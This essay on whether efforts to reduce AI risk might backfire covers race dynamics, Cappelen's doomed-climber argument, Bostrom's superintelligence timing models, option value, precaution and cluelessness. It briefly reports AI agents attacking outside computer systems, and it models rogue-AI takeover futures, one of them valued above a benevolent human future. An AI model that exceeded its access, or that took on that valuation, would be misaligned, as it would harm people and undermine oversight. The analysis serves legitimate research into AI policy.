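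The comparison is very different when there are many competitors. With four companies, each already puts everything it can into capability research, and the risk is 81%. Adding a fifth doesn't change that risk, so any safety improvement it brings about is a net gain. Whether founding Anthropic backfired may therefore depend on how many other serious competitors there would have been. OpenAI and Google's DeepMind were well ahead in 2021, but Meta and Musk's xAI have since joined the race and would probably have done so without Anthropic.

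It also depends on what Anthropic's founders would have done instead. They had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI, so they might have kept building stronger models there. Christiano thought this kind of work, rather than RLHF, was the best argument that safety-minded people had done harm.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen and colleagues, who are philosophers, argue that safety measures may do harm simply by working for a while. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher first, and a fall from there could kill her.

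Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen. They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI is likely to be more powerful when it comes.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

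On this argument, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks absurd. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not grow more dangerous over time.

An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safety may improve fast enough to prevent a failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard relies on fallible people and institutions. They add that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas causing damage requires no precision. Even if AI helped equally with protection and destruction, destruction would sometimes be ahead by chance.

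These points are persuasive if the climb never ends, but much less so if it has a top. Suppose a fall at the first stage does 1 unit of damage, a fall at the second does 2, and so on. The table compares a ten-stage climb with an endless one.

| Chance of falling at each stage | Chance of reaching the top of ten stages | Expected damage, ten stages | Expected damage, endless climb |
|---|---|---|---|
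| 30% | 3% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 11% | 3.4 | 5 |
| 10% | 35% | 3.0 | 10 |
| 5% | 60% | 2.0 | 20 |

In the endless climb, every improvement in safety increases the expected damage. In the ten-stage climb, a small improvement can also increase it, but a large one helps because the climber is much more likely to finish. For AI, the top could be a system that people reliably control and that helps them control its successors. The argument is therefore strongest against weak safety measures, though it extends to all of them if Thorstad is right that the dangerous period may never end.

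Other people accept that failures will happen but want to limit the damage, which challenges the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues answer that undoing harm is harder than preventing it, and that measures to limit damage may also change when failures occur. For example, suppose the damage is the square of AI's power when it fails. A failure that is sure to happen at level 5 does 25 units of damage. Equal chances of failure at levels 2 and 8 do (4 + 64)/2 = 34 units on average, although the average level is still 5. But they concede that some measures can both prevent failures and limit the damage. Restricting an AI system's access to the internet and to other computers could do both.

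The second premise also fails once the damage cannot get worse. A fall from 200 feet is no deadlier than one from 100, so a climber already at a fatal height should have the chalk. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this would limit their argument but suspect that AI could do things worse than killing everyone.

The third objection they consider is that the argument looks only at the first failure. They describe a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and a bystander who can save only the village. Saving the village makes the first attack to succeed much bigger, but it is obviously the right thing to do. They reply that a catastrophe from AI, unlike the terrorist's later attacks, is not certain, and that a small disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one.

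The argument therefore depends on what people do after an early failure. If the climber starts again after a small fall, refusing her the chalk has only added an injury. Accidents sometimes stop a technology, as Fukushima did for German nuclear power. But when OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, Amodei used the incident to argue for a slowdown, and the industry kept going.

If an early failure would prevent extinction, it could be worth terrible losses. With eight billion people alive, a disaster that killed 10,000 would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 800,000. However, tests that expose dangerous behaviour before release could provide a similar warning without killing anyone. These tests are also safety work, and they may persuade people to stop developing more powerful AI rather than only helping them continue.

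### Karnofsky's doubts

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, said in an October 2025 interview excerpted in *Quotes* that even alignment research could do "tremendous harm". A promising method might draw researchers away from a better one and then fail, or it might work well enough to give people a false sense of security. Karnofsky has more reason than most to wonder whether his own work has done harm, because he co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

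Karnofsky also worries that reducing one danger can increase another. Methods that make AI obey its owners reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but they could help a small group of people seize power. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes a similar tradeoff in the number of AI companies. A few companies are easier to regulate than many and can coordinate more easily, but they could end up with enormous power over everyone else.

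In such cases, people can disagree about whether an intervention reduces or increases the total risk even if they agree about everything it does. Suppose a measure cuts the risk of losing control of AI by a fifth and adds two percentage points to the risk of an equally bad dictatorship. Informed people put the risk of losing control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, according to the interviewer, Rob Wiblin. The measure lowers the total risk by eight percentage points if the risk of losing control is 50%, but raises it by almost two if that risk is 0.1%.

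Karnofsky thinks the odds that his work does more good than harm are worse than 51 to 49, and that they move closer to even as people discover more side effects. He still considers AI safety a great cause and is excited to work on it.

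## Which mistake costs more, going too fast or too slow?

Someone who cannot tell whether an intervention will help can still ask which error would be worse. If developers launch superintelligence too soon, it may kill everyone, but if they wait too long, people will die of diseases it could have cured, and some other disaster may strike in the meantime. A person who thinks one error is far worse has reason to guard more against it, even when both seem about equally likely.

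### How deadly is waiting?

By Bostrom's estimate, launching superintelligence at once gives people now alive a longer expected life than never launching, as long as the chance *x* that it kills everyone is below about 97%. The 1,400 years of life expected after a successful launch come from the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If *L* is remaining life expectancy and *q* is the quality of life, the general condition is

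*x* < 1 − (*q*_without × *L*_without)/(*q*_with × *L*_with).

The 97% limit comes almost entirely from the enormous lifespan. If superintelligence raised the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if it also made life twice as good.

But nobody has to choose between launching today and never launching. Waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the risk, while people go on dying. Let *p* be the present risk that a launch kills everyone, *r* the yearly rate at which research lowers it, *d* the yearly chance of dying before a launch and *n* the much smaller chance afterwards. In the basic version of Bostrom's timing model, waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as

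*rp* > *d*(1 − *p*) − *n*.

The left side is the launch risk that a year of research removes. The right side is roughly the share of people who die during that year but would have been saved by a successful launch. The table gives the delay that maximises life expectancy.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
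| 10% | 0 | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(One reader recalculated the table and found that the paper misprints the figure of 31.4 years.) In the model, long delays are best only when the initial risk is high and research makes slow but real progress. Fast research finishes the work before a long delay is needed. When research is very slow, waiting achieves so little that launching immediately is best, even at a 50% chance of killing everyone.

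Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Later versions of the model therefore give less weight to distant years, or to extra years in an already long life. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, discounting each future year by 3% lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after a launch is also twice as good, and extra years lose value as they accumulate, the best delay is 1.1 years.

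In a further version, the speed of safety research can change. Bostrom expects research to progress quickly once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it as an assistant. He expects progress to slow after a year or so, once the easiest problems are solved. In many scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly, then wait a few months to a few years before deploying it widely.

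All these versions overstate how many people would die during a delay. They assume that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. In a world of eight billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year. The actual toll is 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is only about 0.8% of the population, because most people now alive will die decades from now. If the basic model uses the real death rate, the best delay for an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about eleven years, and the risk at launch drops from 19% to about 6%. Allowing for people's ageing makes the best delay slightly shorter.

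The best date also differs from person to person. By the same rule, with risk again falling by 10% a year, an 80-year-old with a 5% yearly chance of dying should want a launch once the risk falls to 32%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country is already as safe as people are after a launch in the model, so they gain from waiting as long as the risk is falling at all. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a society that gives priority to the worst-off should launch sooner.

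### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom bases his analysis on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He does not endorse this view as the whole of ethics, and he writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he described the view as one voice in a "moral parliament", where several ethical theories each get some of the votes on a decision.

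Many commenters thought it deserved few votes or none. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that even people who exist now want more than years of healthy life, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours a later launch but replied that concern for parents favours an earlier one. He thought that how much people want the world to continue belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, which he had set aside.

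Oliver Habryka objected more harshly that judging the launch only by its effect on people now alive is like advising somebody who does not want to die and does not mind killing others to avoid it. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he argued, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. They spend far more on comforts for the living than on storing nuclear waste, he said, and they leave debts to their successors. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

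Habryka's distinction matters because even a little concern for future generations makes the optimal delay much longer. Another commenter recalculated the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would wait eleven years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, which seems a small sacrifice, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

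Other commenters asked why superintelligence should be the only route to a longer life. If ordinary medicine could slow ageing, people would have time to wait. Bostrom accepts this and gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that would cut age-related decline by 90%. A launch 50 years from now might then make sense, since most people could expect to be alive to see it. But the paper gives no estimate of how likely such a treatment is, and the best launch date for existing people depends heavily on that.

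The calculation also assumes that everybody benefits and that death is the worst possible outcome. If only 3,000 billionaires received the treatment, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. If a failed launch could trap people in permanent servitude instead of killing them, the highest acceptable risk would be lower.

### Counting future generations

In his 2003 article *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom reached almost the opposite conclusion, that people who want to maximise the total good should care far more about whether humanity safely settles other star systems than about when. Those settlements could support a vast number of happy lives, so each year of delay loses an enormous amount of possible good, but only a tiny share of the total. If the future could last a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it. Reducing the risk of losing all of it by one percentage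 point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years.

The 2003 article had already acknowledged that speed matters much more to someone who counts only existing people. The two conclusions follow from different values, so they do not conflict.

The size of the difference depends on how long humanity could last. If Thorstad is right that risk may never fall, humanity may have only about a thousand years left on average, as it would if the risk stayed at 0.1% a year. Cutting the immediate risk by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of about ten years. Some people also doubt that anyone should risk present lives on the basis of such speculative numbers, however large.

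Waiting is risky even for someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival, because nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could wipe out humanity before superintelligence is there to prevent it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs this background risk against the risk of launching. The best time to launch is when the yearly drop in launch risk no longer exceeds the yearly background risk. If launch risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 1%. Starting from 20%, that takes almost thirty years.

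This rule is nearly the same as Bostrom's, but the danger of waiting is different. An individual who waits risks dying of old age, while humanity risks extinction from other causes, which is much less likely in any given year. If that background extinction risk were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, humanity should launch when the risk from AI has fallen to about 9%, after roughly eight years. So people who agree that future generations matter most can still disagree about speed if they disagree about how likely extinction from other causes is.

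A leader who fears losing a war may accept a higher risk from launching AGI than is good for humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that a new safety technique could then increase the risk of extinction, if it makes a launch safe enough for that leader to go ahead but not safe enough to be worthwhile for everyone else.

The charity evaluator GiveWell made a similar comparison using a survey of people at a conference on global risks. The median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100 and attributed five of those percentage points to AI. Spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015, the other 14 points come to about 0.16 a year. If safe AI removed all the other risks, getting it ten years sooner would avoid about 1.6 points, so hurrying that much would raise the total risk only if it increased the danger from AI by more than about a third. On the same figures,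 a one-year delay lowers the total risk if it reduces the danger from AI by more than about 3%, which would be easy if researchers used the year well but hard otherwise.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area. Development is permanent, but a society that leaves the area alone can still develop it later. If the society expects to learn more about the costs and benefits, it should be more reluctant to develop now than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests. Economists call the extra value of the reversible choice its option value.

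Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI is safe. Launching safe AI is worth 100, launching unsafe AI is worth 0 and never launching is worth 20. Launching now is then worth 90 on average. Now suppose that society can wait, learn the truth, and launch only if AI is safe. Before counting any cost of delay, waiting is worth

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92.

Waiting is better by 2, although AI is probably safe, because it turns the worst outcome into the tolerable one of never launching.

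However, the wait may become permanent. Let *q* be the chance that this happens if AI is safe. A permanent ban loses 80 if AI is safe and nothing if it is unsafe, because society would not have launched unsafe AI anyway. Waiting is therefore now worth 92 − 72*q*, which is below 90 once *q* exceeds about 2.8%. The table shows how this threshold changes with the chance that AI is safe.

| Chance that AI is safe | Value of launching now | Value of waiting to learn | Launching is better if *q* exceeds |
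|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 99.2 | 0.25% |
| 90% | 90 | 92 | 2.8% |
| 70% | 70 | 76 | 11% |
| 50% | 50 | 60 | 25% |

Even a small chance that a pause would become a permanent ban is enough to justify launching for someone fairly confident that AI is safe, but that chance would have to be quite high for someone who thinks AI is as likely to be unsafe as safe.

The threshold also depends on how bad it would be never to launch. On Bostrom's figures for existing people, a life without superintelligence is worth 40/1,400 of a life with it, or about 3 on this scale. With a 90% chance that AI is safe, launching is better if a pause has more than about a 0.3% chance of becoming permanent. Someone who thinks humanity could flourish for a very long time without superintelligence might value that future at 80, which raises the threshold to 44%. If the best possible future requires superintelligence,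 a permanent ban could be nearly as bad for future generations as extinction, so caring about them does not settle whether to launch or pause.

The example favors waiting because it assumes that society learns for certain whether the system is safe and that delay loses no value. If tests detected only half of unsafe systems, waiting would be worth 91 instead of 92, and the threshold would fall to about 1.4%. If each year of delay reduced the value of a safe launch by 1%, the original advantage of 2 would be gone in just over two years.

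In one version of Bostrom's timing model, nobody knows how dangerous the new system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Developers keep making the system safer and test it repeatedly, and a system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. The tests are too crude to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they still improve the expected outcome by exposing the worst systems. They help only if the people in charge would change their plans after a bad result.

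Arrow and Fisher's argument favours whichever choice is easier to reverse. Nobody could undo the launch of a superintelligence that kills everyone, whereas a pause can normally be lifted, although some earlier bans have lasted for decades. But a patient who dies of cancer in the second year of a pause can't benefit from a launch in the third, so for that patient the pause is irreversible. Option value is therefore a weaker reason to wait when only existing people count.

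### Is too much caution the smaller error?

Grace's 2026 comparison with a person on fire implies that restricting AI too much is by far the smaller error. A society that restricts AI too tightly can notice the mistake and loosen the rules, but if restricting it too little causes extinction, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

The argument can hold even if a ban has serious drawbacks. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, accepts that a delay could mean "dying as our ancestors did" just before a much better age began. Grace thinks this would be a disappointment for the present generation but would make little difference to posterity. Slowing AI would not be unusual, either. Grace lists about ten valuable technologies that have advanced much more slowly than they could have because of safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and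 geoengineering. In Grace's view, societies often slow technologies down out of caution that is probably excessive.

Some of these examples support the other side just as well. According to Grace, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while it killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. If a vaccine could have prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of needless delay led to 50,000 more deaths. Valuable technology can also go unused without any ban. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace uses such cases to show that economic pressure is weaker than people think, so slowing AI is feasible. For the same reason, economic pressure may take a long time to end a restriction that has become pointless.

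A better case against Grace starts from the possibility that AI is not very dangerous. If superintelligence would prevent all 62 million deaths a year, the extinction of eight billion people would be about 130 times as bad as a year's delay, counting only people now alive. But the deaths from delay would be certain, and extinction would not. The table shows how much of the launch risk a year's delay must remove to save more lives than are lost by waiting, allowing for the chance that a launch would have killed everyone anyway.

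| Risk if AI is launched now | Share of that risk a year must remove |
|---|---|
| 1% | 77% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.8% |

Even slow safety research justifies a year's delay if the risk is 20% or more, but almost no research programme could justify one if the risk is 1%. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is an ordinary technology can therefore reasonably consider too much restriction the larger mistake, at least for people now alive. The argument is weaker if superintelligence would take years to produce cures, test them and deliver them to everyone. If it would prevent only a tenth of deaths in its first year, postponing that year would do much less harm.

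Including future generations makes Grace's position much stronger, provided that the restriction lowers the risk from AI and eventually ends, and that no other catastrophe comes first. A restriction that lets a careless rival take the lead or produces a sudden jump in capabilities could itself cause extinction, so the comparison between a recoverable error and a permanent one would no longer apply.

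### The precautionary principle

Some people would answer this question with the precautionary principle, which says roughly that it is better to be safe than sorry. Governments adopted a fairly weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version still leaves governments to decide which measures are worth their cost. A stronger version forbids any step that could cause grave harm until somebody has proved it safe.

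The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government that bans nuclear power because of possible accidents may cause deaths from coal smoke. A government that keeps a new medicine off the market until it is certain to be safe may let patients who needed it die. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some of the dangers and overlook the rest.

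This objection applies well to AI. The strong principle forbids launching superintelligence, which nobody can prove safe. It also forbids a pause, since nobody can prove that it will not help a reckless rival or become permanent. Letting development continue is no safer, and even tests that might show which option is best could go wrong.

Sunstein has defended narrower precautionary principles for catastrophic and irreversible harms, under which a society might spend more than the expected damage to avoid the worst outcome or to keep its options open. When nobody can estimate the probabilities, it may make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For AI, that rule would favour delay if only a launch could lead to extinction. But a badly designed pause could also end in extinction, so the options may all have the same worst outcome. Choosing between them would then require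 at least a rough estimate of the probabilities.

### Is it worse to cause harm than to allow it?

In the comparison so far, a death counts the same whether somebody caused it or failed to prevent it. Many philosophers think that causing harm is worse. Most people would condemn a surgeon who killed one healthy patient and used the organs to save five others, even though refusing would leave five people dead instead of one.

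In his paper, Bostrom notes that *x*, the risk that launching superintelligence kills everyone, could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. By the simplest calculation, then, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. In a discussion of the paper, a commenter argued that almost everybody would find the certain killing horrible, and that the 97% risk to everyone is even worse because it may leave no future generations. Bostrom replied that the calculation was about life expectancy and did not show that such a risk was acceptable. He added that there may be a moral difference between actively killing people and allowing technological progress to continue.

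But a company that launches a superintelligence does more than allow progress to continue. If the launch kills people, the company has killed them. A heart patient can consent to risky surgery, but most of the billions of people a launch would endanger, including children, would never have agreed to the risk. This counts against a reckless launch, even for someone who accepts all of Bostrom's figures on life expectancy.

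It is less clear what the distinction implies for a government. A government that does nothing allows both the dangers and the cures, while a ban on AI development may reduce the danger but also stops people from producing cures. In the same discussion, one commenter called delayed medical progress a forgone benefit rather than a harm. Another replied that someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head has harmed the patient. Philosophers generally agree that blocking a rescue is worse than failing to attempt one. A ban on AI is less straightforward, because the rescue itself might kill everyone, and stopping a dangerous rescue can protect people.

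A government that gives extra weight to harm it causes will be slower to intervene. In the first section's example, a measure lowers the risk from 10% to 8% if its premise is true and raises it to 13% if the premise is false, so it reduces the expected risk only if the premise is more than 60% likely to be true. If harm caused by the measure counts twice as much as harm it prevents, that threshold rises to 75%. For an AI company deciding whether to launch, the same extra weight favours waiting, because any deaths from the launch would be harm the company caused.

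## Should one act when the sign of the effect is unknown?

A government or charity can seldom be sure whether its attempt to influence AI will help or backfire. The standard advice in decision theory is to act anyway if the expected value is positive. The expected value is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability, with harms counted as negative, so odds of 51 to 49 in favor of helping can be enough to justify acting.

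Suppose a project will either lower the risk of human extinction by one in 10,000 or raise it by the same amount, with odds of 51 to 49 in its favour. With eight billion people alive, each change is equivalent to 800,000 lives, so the project saves an average of

0.51 × 800,000 − 0.49 × 800,000 = 16,000 lives.

Few charities do this well, but a small change in the assumptions would reverse the result. If the possible harm were only 5% larger than the possible benefit, the project would lose 3,600 lives on average. Anyone who relies on odds this close needs to know both the odds and the stakes to within a few per cent.

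Running many projects with uncertain effects can raise the chance of doing good overall. If 10,000 independent projects had effects of equal size, and each had a 51% chance of doing good, the chance that they did good overall would be about 98%. But AI projects often rest on the same premise, for instance that researchers can learn to control later models by studying today's. If that premise is false, many of the projects could backfire together.

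Karnofsky can therefore put the odds at slightly worse than 51 to 49 and still be enthusiastic about AI safety. The harder problem is that perhaps nobody can tell odds of 51 to 49 from 49 to 51.

### Facts that would reverse the verdict

Bostrom calls a fact or argument a "crucial consideration" if it would reverse a verdict about what to do rather than merely adjust it. The dispute over compute overhang contains several. A pause looks good because it gives safety research more time, until one considers the risk of a sudden jump afterwards. It looks good again if catching up quickly means less time with the most dangerous models, unless the haste is dangerous enough to outweigh that benefit. Someone who stopped at any of these points would have a plausible argument but might reach the wrong conclusion.

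Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that people who try to improve the distant future have found many considerations that reverse their view of whether an action helps or harms, so they are probably still missing some. For example, early warnings about advanced AI may have encouraged people to found the companies now racing to build it. One forum commenter doubted this example, guessing that most of those who gave the warnings already thought the warnings might do harm. If so, the discovery changed a guess about whether the warnings would help or harm rather than overturning a confident belief.

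An undiscovered fact could strengthen the case for a project as easily as weaken it, so the mere possibility of such a fact does not seem to be a reason to change course. Whether this argument works depends on the kind of ignorance involved.

### Two kinds of cluelessness

Hilary Greaves's paper *Cluelessness* begins with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both of them and everyone they meet. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds can change which child they conceive. The consequences of helping then include that child's whole life and the lives of any descendants, which probably matter far more than one safe crossing.

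These effects do not reliably cancel out in reality. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will typically be about 80 units from zero. If helping the old lady is worth one unit, the unforeseen effects will almost certainly outweigh that benefit, so nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping her will turn out better than walking past.

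But the unforeseen effects do cancel in expectation. Helping her might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might walking past, through an equally plausible chain of events. Since there is no reason to think either is more likely, one can give them equal probability and decide on the foreseeable benefit alone. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

The philosopher James Lenman objects to assigning equal probabilities out of ignorance, because the probabilities can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about a book's cover could give it a 50% chance of being red, by counting "red" and "not red", or a 10% chance, by counting ten colours. Greaves replies that this shows only that the method needs limits. Statisticians often start from a similar neutral assumption when they interpret medical trials, and few people reject medical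 advice for that reason.

Complex cluelessness is more troubling. It arises when there are reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be better, reasons to think that the other's will, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives also affects population size, and there are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so having arguments on both sides doesn't justify giving each side a 50% probability.

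Attempts to influence AI mostly involve complex cluelessness. For example, an American slowdown might reassure China, or China might suspect a trap. The evidence for each view includes historical precedents, official statements and game theory, which can't be weighed on a common scale. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make cluelessness a problem even for everyday choices.

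### Beliefs without a single number

One response to complex cluelessness is to choose the most reasonable probability and calculate as usual. Greaves allows that this may be right, but also explores using imprecise credences. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A person with imprecise credences uses every probability distribution that the evidence does not rule out, instead of just one. In the first section's example, a measure is worthwhile only if its premise is more than 60% likely to be true. Someone whose evidence allows anything from 50% to 70% cannot say whether that measure is worthwhile.

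Greaves sets out three rules for choosing when the probability distributions disagree. The most liberal permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every distribution. If some distributions favour a pause and others favour carrying on, both are permissible. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no distribution favours an alternative, so in this case neither is permissible, even though one of them has to happen. Under the third rule, there is no fact about whether either is permissible.

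DiGiovanni uses a dominance rule close to the liberal one, under which one act is better than another only if it has a higher expected value on every distribution in the set. Two acts are incomparable when neither dominates and their expected values are not equal on every distribution. Incomparability differs from a tie, which any small advantage would break.

DiGiovanni illustrates the difference with the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, which nearly 34,000 people signed. Someone might give the signatories' opinion some weight but still have no idea whether a pause would raise or lower the risk. If the number of signatories rose to 40,000, that person would have slightly more evidence for a pause. If they had thought a pause exactly as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, they should now favour a pause. DiGiovanni thinks it more reasonable for them to still have no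 idea.

### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni's conclusion is that nobody is justified in preferring any available act to any other on the basis of its total consequences, counting everyone affected equally. The argument has three premises:

1. To justify such a preference, one must expect that an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would give the preferred act a higher expected value.
2. If one's picture of the consequences is too coarse, there are no grounds for that expectation, and a best guess would be arbitrary.
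3. Everyone's picture of the total consequences is that coarse.

The third premise rests on what DiGiovanni calls unawareness. Some possible outcomes are ones nobody has thought of, and people have described others only vaguely, as in "misaligned AI takes over", which covers many futures of very different value.

A person could group together all the possibilities they have not thought of and assume that the good and bad ones balance. DiGiovanni objects that the possibilities people do think of are a biased sample, because what people think of depends on their interests and whom they talk to. When somebody discovers a new way for a project to backfire, it is unclear how much more pessimistic they should be about what else they have missed. A commenter, Robi Rahman, replied that if such discoveries reveal a bias, one should correct for it and act on the better estimate. DiGiovanni answered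 that the discoveries suggest corrections in several directions, with no clear way to combine them.

DiGiovanni illustrates how this affects a decision by modelling a piece of AI safety work that changes the chances of four long-term futures. In three, the values of a rogue AI, benevolent humans or malevolent humans permanently shape a civilisation that spreads through space. The fourth covers everything else, including extinction. The table shows two versions of the calculation, which differ only in the value assigned to the benevolent human future.

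| Future | Change in probability | Value, first version | Contribution | Value, second version | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent human | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent human | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Other | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 | | −0.0122 |

In both versions, the work achieves its aim of cutting the chance of a rogue AI future by two percentage points. It does good overall only if the benevolent human future is worth more than 1.42. DiGiovanni considers anything from 0.2 to 2 defensible, because well-meaning humans might permanently commit to their values before thinking them through. Someone weighing both versions would need to put more than 68% on the first to favour the work, and DiGiovanni sees no principled way to choose that weight.

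Many readers will object to valuing a rogue AI future at 0.7 when the benevolent human one may be worth only 0.2. DiGiovanni allows values from 0 to 1 for the rogue AI future because such an AI might create something worthwhile. If that future is worth 0, the work does good even in the second version, with a total of +0.0018.

The changes in probability are uncertain too. DiGiovanni's range for the work's effect on the probability of rogue AI runs from a fall of two percentage points to a rise of one. The probability could rise if the work sped up capabilities or made companies complacent. Moving even half a percentage point of probability from the benevolent human future to the rogue AI one would do harm if the human future was better. So a person who cares only about preventing catastrophe can ignore most of the speculation about what distant futures are worth, but still has to ask whether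 the work makes catastrophe less likely.

### Is success more likely than harm?

Greaves and William MacAskill defend giving priority to the far future in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They accept that funding AI safety could do harm, but consider it "overly pessimistic" to insist that success is no more likely than harm. The people doing the work are trying to make AI safer, which should make that result more likely. This is a good reason to expect a positive effect when people understand what they are trying to change, but a weaker one when the effort has large side effects, as the founding of AI companies by people worried about AI has shown.

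Greaves and MacAskill also consider people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help distant generations and might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without imagining what science could do. They do not think this example defeats expected value reasoning. They argue that people already act rationally on incomplete information, and that being unaware of a possibility is another way of lacking information. DiGiovanni distinguishes unawareness from ordinary uncertainty, because someone who does not know which horse will win can still list the horses, whereas someone unaware of the important outcomes cannot say what they are weighing.

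To answer the worry about imprecision, Greaves and MacAskill calculate how pessimistic one would have to be before AI safety did less good than bednets. Suppose there will be only 10^14 future people, the risk of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001%, and $1 billion of careful spending removes only 0.001% of that risk. The spending then saves

10^14 × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10,000 lives,

or 0.001 lives per $100. They think no reasonable set of distributions would include one this pessimistic.

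But all three numbers concern the size of the benefit, and the calculation assumes that the spending reduces the risk. DiGiovanni objects that this greatly understates the potential to backfire. If the spending raised the risk by the same proportion, 10,000 lives would be lost. A larger future population would multiply the harm as much as the benefit, so high stakes make it important to know whether the spending helps, but they aren't evidence that it does.

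### Acting on one's best guess

In August 2026, an EA Forum competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument attracted 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that none significantly changed the judges' minds, though DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

Michael Dickens defends acting on one's best guess, arguing that unawareness of possible consequences affects every decision. For example, people eat sandwiches even though they cannot list every way a sandwich might kill them or estimate dangers they have never imagined. DiGiovanni replies that people understand sandwiches fairly well and have eaten many without harm, whereas nobody has seen how a civilisation develops after superintelligence.

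Dickens accepts that the distant future is harder to predict but denies that prediction becomes impossible beyond some point. In Dickens's view, dice, wars and the effects of AI policy differ only in how predictable they are, and good forecasters do better than chance on wars without listing every possibility. People can also have good reasons that they cannot state; mathematicians, for example, often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. Dickens would count the open letter's extra 6,000 signatures as a small piece of evidence if they were more than expected.

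A forecaster who predicts when a war will end eventually finds out whether the prediction was right, as does a mathematician who waits for a proof. The comparison with AI policy is incomplete because nobody finds out whether a policy did more good than harm in total, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Intuitions about such policies could therefore be better than chance or systematically worse. DiGiovanni also points out that skilled forecasters' estimates of AI risk still differ by several orders of magnitude after long debate. The comparison works much better for narrower questions, such as whether a safety method reduces bad behaviour in tests, because best guesses about those have a track record.

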